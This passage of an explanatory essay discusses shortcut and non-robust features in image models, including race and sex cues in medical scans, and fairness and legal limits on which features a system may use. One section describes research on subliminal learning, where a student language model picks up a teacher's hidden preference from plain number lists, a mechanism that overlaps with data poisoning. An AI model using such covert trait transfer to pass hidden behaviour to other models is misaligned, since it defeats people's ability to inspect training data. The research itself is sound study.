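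Gichoya and colleagues argued that the networks couldn't be relying on local differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because the networks also worked on other hospitals' images. But if several hospitals share the same habit, a cue based on it will work in all of them. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel of experts suggested that one such habit may be using portable X-ray machines more often for some groups of patients. These machines take X-rays at the bedside with the patient lying down, which changes the position of the collarbones. The panel also pointed to how clearly the bones show up, which may reflect bone density.

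*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from medical images mostly to non-biological factors of this kind. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found most of the race signal outside the heart, in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound but did not predict race well. What they did learn about race seemed to come from known confounders, which are other factors that vary with race.

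A network that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained only a final classifier to predict race from its output. The AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained to predict race from the start. On data from another hospital, cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but cropping made no difference on data from the original hospital. Gichoya and colleagues had written that networks "appear to make use of this capability" in producing unequal results for different groups. Their experiments didn't test that claim, and Sutariya and Petersen's results make it less certain.

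### Sex in the retina, and beer in the knee

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier surprising result with photographs of the back of the eye. Networks trained on images from 284,335 patients predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on two test sets. Maps of the image regions a network weighted most mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. However, the researchers made these maps with smaller, separate networks, which may not have used the same cue as the main ones.

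Both test sets came from the same two sources as the training images, which may have helped. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, tested their own networks on a more varied group of patients and reached only 0.80. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes another network whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data, and which relied on the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, rather than the optic disc. By 2020 other researchers had proposed signs that people could use to tell sex from these photographs. But a more recent study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

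Sex has known effects on the body, but Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *Scientific Reports*, chose targets that an X-ray shouldn't reveal. They trained ResNet-18 networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on differences in equipment and on markers of the clinical site, and they could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers blocked one cue, the networks learned another. Such cues can help predict who drinks beer even if the bone shows no trace of it. Suppose one clinic's machine makes slightly darker images and fewer of that clinic's patients drink beer. A network that recognises the darker images can then predict better than chance who avoids beer.

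By Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, the darkness of the image is a useful feature, and perhaps even a robust one. But its correlation with the label depends on which patients go to which clinic, so the correlation could disappear in another city even if no one altered the images. Testing the model on held-out images from the same clinics can't reveal this problem.

### A preference passed on through numbers

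Text has no obvious counterpart to changing every pixel value by a few steps, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The closest parallel to the mislabelled training sets is an effect called subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and co-workers reported it in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

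1. Give a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love owls."
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. Take a second copy of the original model, the student, and train it further on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
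5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names the animal that the teacher model favors. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, the teacher favored cats and the student trained on 25,800 lists. The student then named "cat" between 3% and 87% of the time, depending on the training method.

The 3% came from adjusting all of the student's weights. The 87% came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original table of weights W₀ unchanged and learns only a correction to it:

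W = W₀ + B · A

At rank 1, B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, training adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million, so it can change the model in far fewer ways.

This difference led to a dispute. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues replied that low ranks need larger training steps, and that Nief and colleagues had used one step size for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the step size for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred it, so subliminal learning doesn't depend on LoRA. But Feng and colleagues chose the step size that produced the strongest preference, so their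 figures show how large the effect can be, not its usual size.

The effect can also depend heavily on the wording around the question. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with an opening line that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same opening line, but in only 0.9% when the line identified it as Qwen, its real name. They found no subliminal learning in another model, Llama 3.1.

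### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the most detailed explanation. They compare the teacher's internal activations h with and without the instruction about the animal, and average the difference over many prompts x:

v = E[ h(instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x) ]

The result is a steering vector, a direction that shifts the model towards the trait when added to its activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along v, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. The student can match those numbers better by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also makes it more likely to say "cat" when asked about animals.

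Blank and colleagues checked this by removing v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and students trained on those numbers hardly acquired the preference. Undoing the student's shift after training removed more than half of the effect. Whether steering worked also predicted which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals in one model, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and subliminal learning failed for all four.

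This can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model learned part of a skill from its teacher, and a single steering vector reproduced only some of what the student had learned. On counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher hadn't practised, the student was right 11.1% of the time. The original model was right 0.1% of the time, and with the best steering vector it was never right.

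The theory explains why the teacher and the student usually need to start from the same model. Different models represent concepts along different directions, so the shift that helps one model predict the cat-lover's numbers won't generally help another. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen produced with the same trait.

The condition isn't absolute, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A related effect, phantom transfer, occurs more readily between different models. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, and a filter removes open references to the teacher's preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later researchers found that people and language models can often still identify the preference by reading the answers, so the answers'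 ordinary meaning may transmit it.

### Is it the same phenomenon?

In both subliminal learning and the experiments with mislabelled images, a model learns something from another model's output that people can't find there, and it does so from many weak signals that point the same way. Blank and colleagues found that each training step on a steered teacher's numbers contains a small but consistent push along the steering vector.

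The image experiments and the number experiment differ in what the second model needs to start with. In the image experiments, the second network starts from scratch and can have a different architecture. Mouton and colleagues avoided pretrained weights because they would bring in features from elsewhere. The second network still classifies real images correctly, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in those images. In the number experiment, the student starts as a copy of the teacher's base model. It succeeds if it comes to share the teacher's preference for owls, which is neither correct nor incorrect. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the numbers have any connection with owls outside the model.

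On this evidence, the two are different phenomena. A signal that depends on one model's internal directions is closer to Nakkiran's adversarial bugs than to a non-robust feature of the data, although the weak transfer between models means the distinction isn't sharp. Nief and colleagues list adversarial examples among related work but don't test the connection. One test would be to train two new networks on Nakkiran's examples, one with the same starting weights as the attacked network and one with different weights. If only the first learned anything about the true classes, that would show that adversarial bugs can pass on information the way a teacher's numbers do.

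## Which features should a system be allowed to use?

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the network gets 90% of new scans right. It relies partly on a faint pattern that no radiologist recognises, and would get only 86% right without it. Should the hospital let the network use the pattern?

Whether a system should be allowed to use a pattern depends on where the pattern comes from. A pattern that helps a model detect pneumonia in X-rays might be an early sign of the disease that doctors haven't discovered. It might come from the hospital's portable X-ray machine, which staff use for patients too ill to stand, who have pneumonia more often than others. Or it might reflect the patients' race or sex, if pneumonia is more common in one group at the hospital.

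The training loss doesn't distinguish features a system should use from those it shouldn't, because it falls by the same amount in all three cases. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call for "human priors", preferences about features that people have to add to the training because accuracy alone doesn't supply them. Accuracy on test images doesn't separate the features either. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, point out that real datasets often contain so much redundant information that very different rules are about equally accurate.

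They illustrate this with tiny artificial images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify every image, but the network learned the corner rule each time they trained it. An engineer who looked only at its accuracy would not have known there was another rule.

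### Features that survive an attack

One possible rule permits a feature only if it stays useful after any change to the input within a stated limit. Adversarial training makes a model favor roughly these features, and researchers can use it without knowing what the features are.

For the hospital, though, the rule doesn't reliably separate medical evidence from irrelevant cues. It would exclude an early sign of pneumonia that appears only as a very slight change in lung texture, but admit an obvious trace of the portable machine, such as a printed letter. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) lists such device markers among the clinically irrelevant cues that imaging models exploit. The rule would also let a network infer a patient's sex from bone size, which no small perturbation changes. And a pattern may survive changes of 1/255 but not of 8/255, and nothing about pneumonia determines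 which limit is right.

### Features that people can see or explain

Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" only if its rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. By that standard, the hospital would exclude the pattern until someone could explain it. Radiologists could then check the network's reasoning, and patients could learn the reasons for their diagnosis.

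But this rule excludes whatever experts don't know yet. Buckner gives the example of birds that have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to a person may be vivid to another bird, and a biologist who considered only the colours people see might not understand why the birds choose the mates they do. Doctors don't always require an explanation before using a treatment. They prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly how it works, because trials have shown that it helps.

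Features that everyone understands can also mislead. Ross and colleagues describe a model, studied by Rich Caruana and co-workers, that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. The correlation was real, but it arose because patients with asthma had received better care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have given low priority to some of its most vulnerable patients. An expert could spot this mistake in a rule about asthma much more easily than in a faint pattern.

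### Features tied to the disease

The asthma case suggests a rule that a feature must be causally connected to the disease itself, not just to the way a hospital treats people. If the rule allowed only causes of pneumonia, it would exclude almost everything on an X-ray, including white patches on the lung, which are an effect of pneumonia.

The rule therefore has to allow effects of the disease as well. But then it also allows the trace of the portable machine, since pneumonia can make patients too ill to stand, and staff then bring the machine to the bed. Unlike a direct effect of the disease, this trace depends on a decision by the staff, and another hospital may decide differently.

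It is easier to test whether a feature stays useful from one hospital to another. Suppose half of the portable scans at one hospital show pneumonia, compared with a tenth of the others. The trace that a portable machine leaves in its scans is then good evidence of pneumonia at that hospital. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, every scan has the trace, so it doesn't help identify who is ill.

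This test can also go wrong. If several hospitals use portable machines in the same way, the trace will look like a stable sign of disease, much as shared habits may have helped networks predict race at more than one hospital. It would also exclude a cue that works only at the first hospital, even if that hospital never intends to use the network elsewhere and regularly checks that its practices haven't changed.

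### Artefacts that are useful once understood

Buckner argues that the debate about non-robust features has overlooked the possibility that they could be artefacts, patterns that an instrument or a method of processing reliably produces when it interacts with the world. Researchers first assumed that these features were noise. The experiments with mislabelled images then made it tempting to conclude that they must be real properties of the things in the pictures.

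A lens flare, for example, shows where a light source is and how strong it is, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape, which depends partly on the lens. Buckner also describes having visual migraines, in which a jagged shape spreads across the field of vision, while cycling through a particular forest in Germany on sunny days. They happened nowhere else during that stay, so a migraine was a perfect sign of being in the forest, even though the jagged shape came from Buckner's brain.

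Artefacts mislead people who don't know their cause. Because of the Doppler effect, a train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away, and a listener who doesn't know this might think the horn itself had changed. Forecasters who understand the effect use the same kind of shift in radar waves to measure how fast rain is moving.

The trace of the portable machine is an artefact too. Once radiologists know its source, they can infer from it that a member of staff thought the patient was too ill to stand. The hospital could then record that judgement directly and let doctors decide how much it should count.

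Whether something is an artefact also depends on what people want to do with it. A fan counted 721 lens flares in one *Star Trek* film, and the director wanted them there. Buckner's more technical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When someone uses a limited number of waves to rebuild a signal that contains a sudden jump, the result overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot is useful for locating the jump but misleading about how high the signal goes.

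### Green, grue and protein folding

Buckner connects this to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements lead to different predictions about emeralds after that date.

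"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because its use is already established. Engineers face a similar problem when two features fit all their training images equally well. They need another reason to expect that one of them will keep working.

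Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, suggested that evolution provides such a reason. People notice that green things are alike because noticing it helped their ancestors survive. This gives some grounds for trusting the features that people find natural, but it doesn't show that other features will fail. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually replace people's inborn sense of similarity with whatever categories worked best.

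Buckner thinks neural networks could give science a different starting point. In its first protein-folding competition, the AI system AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Other researchers have suggested that such networks rely on complicated patterns spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these patterns resemble the non-robust features of images, and asks whether biologists should rely on them if nobody can understand them.

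Buckner thinks the answer depends on whether the patterns are artefacts and on what the biologists want to achieve. Researchers would first need to sort non-robust features into types and find out which network designs produce each type. Goh's two examples are a start. Buckner would consider keeping features that combine many weak clues, but sees little reason to keep a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one, because the useful part would work better alone.

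Researchers can also check whether very different methods find the same pattern, which would make it less likely to be an artefact of one method. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that many non-robust features that help networks trained with labels are much less useful to networks trained without them. But this check wouldn't rule out the pattern left by the portable machine, because that pattern is in the X-rays themselves, where any method could find it.

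Another test is to change the pattern and see whether anything else changes. Treating Buckner's migraine would not have changed the forest. But if biologists could use a pattern in a protein to make it fold in a chosen way, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artefact. Buckner warns that this test may be too strict, since some sciences use patterns that hold in many situations but that nobody can manipulate.

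The hospital could run a similar test on patients who were scanned on both machines on the same day. If the network's prediction changed with the machine, the prediction would depend partly on the machine and not only on the patient's lungs.

### The case for leaving unexplained features out

Scientists can spend years finding out whether a pattern is an artefact, but a hospital has to diagnose patients in the meantime. If its system uses a fragile pattern, a new scanner or a different way of compressing images may erase that pattern without anyone noticing. In most of the medical tasks Mouton and colleagues studied, networks trained to avoid such patterns performed better on corrupted images.

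Fragile patterns also make deliberate manipulation easier. Someone could support a false insurance claim by altering a scan so that the network reports a disease while a doctor sees no change in the image.

Unexplained features also make it harder to explain a diagnosis, as Ilyas and colleagues warned. If the hospital's network bases a diagnosis partly on the faint pattern, a complete account of its reasons would mean nothing to a radiologist, and a readable one, such as a circle around a cloudy patch on the lung, would leave the pattern out. The radiologist might check the patch and agree with the diagnosis without ever learning that the faint pattern had been decisive.

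These objections matter more in some uses than in others. If a network only suggests proteins for a laboratory to test, an unexplained pattern can waste time and money, but the laboratory will find most of the errors. If a network decides which patients go home without seeing a doctor, nobody may catch its errors in time. Requiring stronger evidence for unexplained features as the stakes rise therefore seems more reasonable than banning or permitting them everywhere. For the hospital, that evidence would include tests at other hospitals and the comparison of the two machines.

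### Features that stand in for race or sex

Even a stable pattern may be unacceptable if it works by revealing a patient's race or sex. A rule against using any feature correlated with such a trait would exclude most of the X-ray, since networks can predict race from many parts of it. The rule would still allow the portable machine's trace if staff used that machine equally often for every group.

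Some of these traits matter medically. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of breast cancer, which sex directly affects. They argue that a model should rely on sex in this case only as much as its true causal effect warrants. Race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and this effect can vary by place and over time. They leave it to the people who deploy a model to decide whether it may use race as a stand-in for such causes.

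A less strict rule would judge a system by its errors instead of its features. Yang and colleagues compared how often networks missed illness in different groups and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. They then froze each network's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' age, race or sex from them. The more accurate the classifier was, the larger the gap in errors tended to be, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. This is a good reason to check whether the networks used these traits in their diagnoses, though it doesn't prove that they did. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a newer type of model for chest X-rays had larger gaps between groups than radiologists did.

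When the task was to recognise healthy scans, Yang and colleagues found that models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match what actually happens. A hospital may have to accept either that a predicted risk of 20% is more accurate for one group than for another, or that the network misses more illness in one of them.

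### Features that people consider fair

Another approach is to ask the public. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit crimes. They told respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, used such a program to help decide who could go free on bail, then asked whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire.

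These are the answers of the 196 participants who came from an online job platform. The rest of each row was neutral.

| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
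| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

In one group of participants, most people judged five of the ten inputs unfair, although none of these inputs directly records a person's race or sex. This group was more educated and more liberal than the population. The other 380 participants were more representative, and they ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with one another less.

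Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties that might explain these judgements. Participants rated how reliable, relevant and private each kind of information was, and whether a person could choose to change it. They also rated whether it could cause someone to breach bail, whether using it could create a vicious cycle or harm legally protected groups, and whether it could result from belonging to such a group. In a pilot survey, people gave relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers.

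A simple statistical model used a person's eight ratings to predict whether that person would call an input fair. It was right 88% of the time for the first group, compared with 57% for always answering "fair" (counting neutral answers as fair). The two properties about protected groups did not contribute significantly to its predictions. The same model worked for most participants, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people weigh the properties in similar ways and disagree mainly about the facts, especially about what causes what. They hope data could settle some of these disagreements.

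That conclusion may be too optimistic. Someone who already thinks using school grades is unfair may rate them as irrelevant for that reason. The researchers showed that asking about fairness hardly changed the overall distribution of the other ratings. But each person's ratings could still have shifted to match their own judgment of fairness, which would make those judgments easier to predict.

The results also don't carry over directly to the X-rays. Most participants thought it unfair to hold relatives' crimes against a defendant, yet doctors routinely ask about relatives' illnesses, which patients can't choose either. People can't judge a pattern that nobody can describe, though they could judge its source once someone found it. Public approval also doesn't guarantee that an input is harmless. Almost all participants accepted using current charges, even though charges depend partly on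 where the police patrol and whom they arrest.

### Why deleting a feature often fails

Once people agree to exclude a feature, the obvious step is to delete it. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) cites evidence that networks trained to detect COVID-19 may have relied on a marker in the X-rays. A hospital could crop out such a marker before training.

But other parts of the image may carry the same information. Suppose the marker always identifies the portable machine, and nine fainter signs, such as contrast and the position of the arms, each identify it in 80% of scans. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the nine identifies the machine 98% of the time, so cropping out the marker would barely make the machine harder to identify. When Hill and colleagues prevented networks from using one cue in knee X-rays, the networks learned another.

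Deleting all ten signs would also remove a lot of medical evidence, since a change in contrast can indicate disease.

### Penalising forbidden regions

Ross and colleagues leave the forbidden information in the image but penalise the network for responding to it. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss for one image is

L(x, y) + λ · Σ over d of ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ over k of log p_k )²

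The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second term, A_d is 1 if people have marked pixel value d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. The derivative measures how much the network's output responds to a slight change in that pixel value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test the method, the researchers added a small grey square to a corner of each MNIST digit. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for digit y, so every 3 had a square of brightness 180 and every 7 had one of 80. In the test images, the brightness was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy on the test images rose to about the 96% that the same network achieved on ordinary MNIST.

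They preferred a penalty to deletion because people may mark the wrong pixels, and a penalty still lets the network use those pixels if they are important enough. People don't need to mark the whole dataset. In the example with coloured pixels, marking 50 images, or about 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network switch rules, as long as every training batch included some of them.

Choosing λ is difficult because engineers usually set such values by measuring accuracy on held-out data. Held-out scans from the same hospital contain the same misleading cue, so the penalty could appear to make the model worse. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two terms are about the same size.

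If nobody knows which region to forbid, researchers can train a network, find the pixels that influence it most, forbid those, and train again. Each round gives a different network, and an expert can choose the one that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits with grey squares, one extra round restored normal accuracy, though in the last round the network sometimes used the squares again.

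The hospital could use this method against a marker in the corner of a scan. It would be of little use against a faint pattern spread over the lungs, because forbidding the network to use that region would also stop it from using the lungs. The penalty also covers only very small changes to each pixel, and a very confident network's output may barely respond to a small change in a feature it relies on.

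A concept bottleneck model bases its diagnosis on concepts that people have chosen, such as fluid in the lung. One part of the model estimates these concepts, and a second part makes the diagnosis from those estimates alone, so an unexplained pattern can't affect the diagnosis directly. But the first part can still use any region of the image, and it may use the portable machine's trace to guess whether there is fluid in the lung. Choosing familiar concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that the model estimates them from acceptable evidence.

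### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Yang and colleagues tested several ways of making networks rely less on age, race and sex. One method trains a network to diagnose disease while training a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features. It also trains the first network to make those predictions fail. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images can also make race harder to detect and improve fairness.

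On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the share of enlarged hearts that an ordinary network missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best correction methods nearly closed this gap, and the corrected networks were about as accurate overall.

Yang and colleagues then took networks trained on scans from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but the same wasn't true of fairness. They examined 16 combinations of a disease label and a patient trait. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three others the relation was positive but weak.

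In another test, they trained a network on Californian X-rays to recognise healthy scans. The network was fair in California, where it wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

A hospital that has only its own data can still improve its chances of choosing a network with a small gap between patient groups on outside data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease label and trait, networks whose internal features revealed the least about patients' groups had smaller gaps on average than networks chosen for having the smallest gap on the original data. Training against a second network gave the best results of the methods tested. Removing demographic information therefore helps, but a hospital still has to measure the errors on its own patients.

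### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI in certain regulated products, probably including the pneumonia classifier, and AI for listed sensitive uses such as credit scoring. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed uses will start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both sets of rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management.

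The act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and correct it, which may take information they would otherwise have to avoid. Yang and colleagues, for example, could measure differences between racial groups only in datasets that recorded patients' race. A new Article 4a (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) lets providers process specially protected personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, organisations using high-risk systems, and those providing or using other AI systems, may also do so if they need the data to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital could therefore be allowed to use race to check its network for bias even if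 it didn't want the network to use race in a diagnosis.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits, and it entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. The law doesn't require a lender to prove that each reason causes default, so a stable correlation may be enough. But if a model rejected someone because of a pattern that nobody could describe, the lender would struggle to give a reason that was both specific and true.
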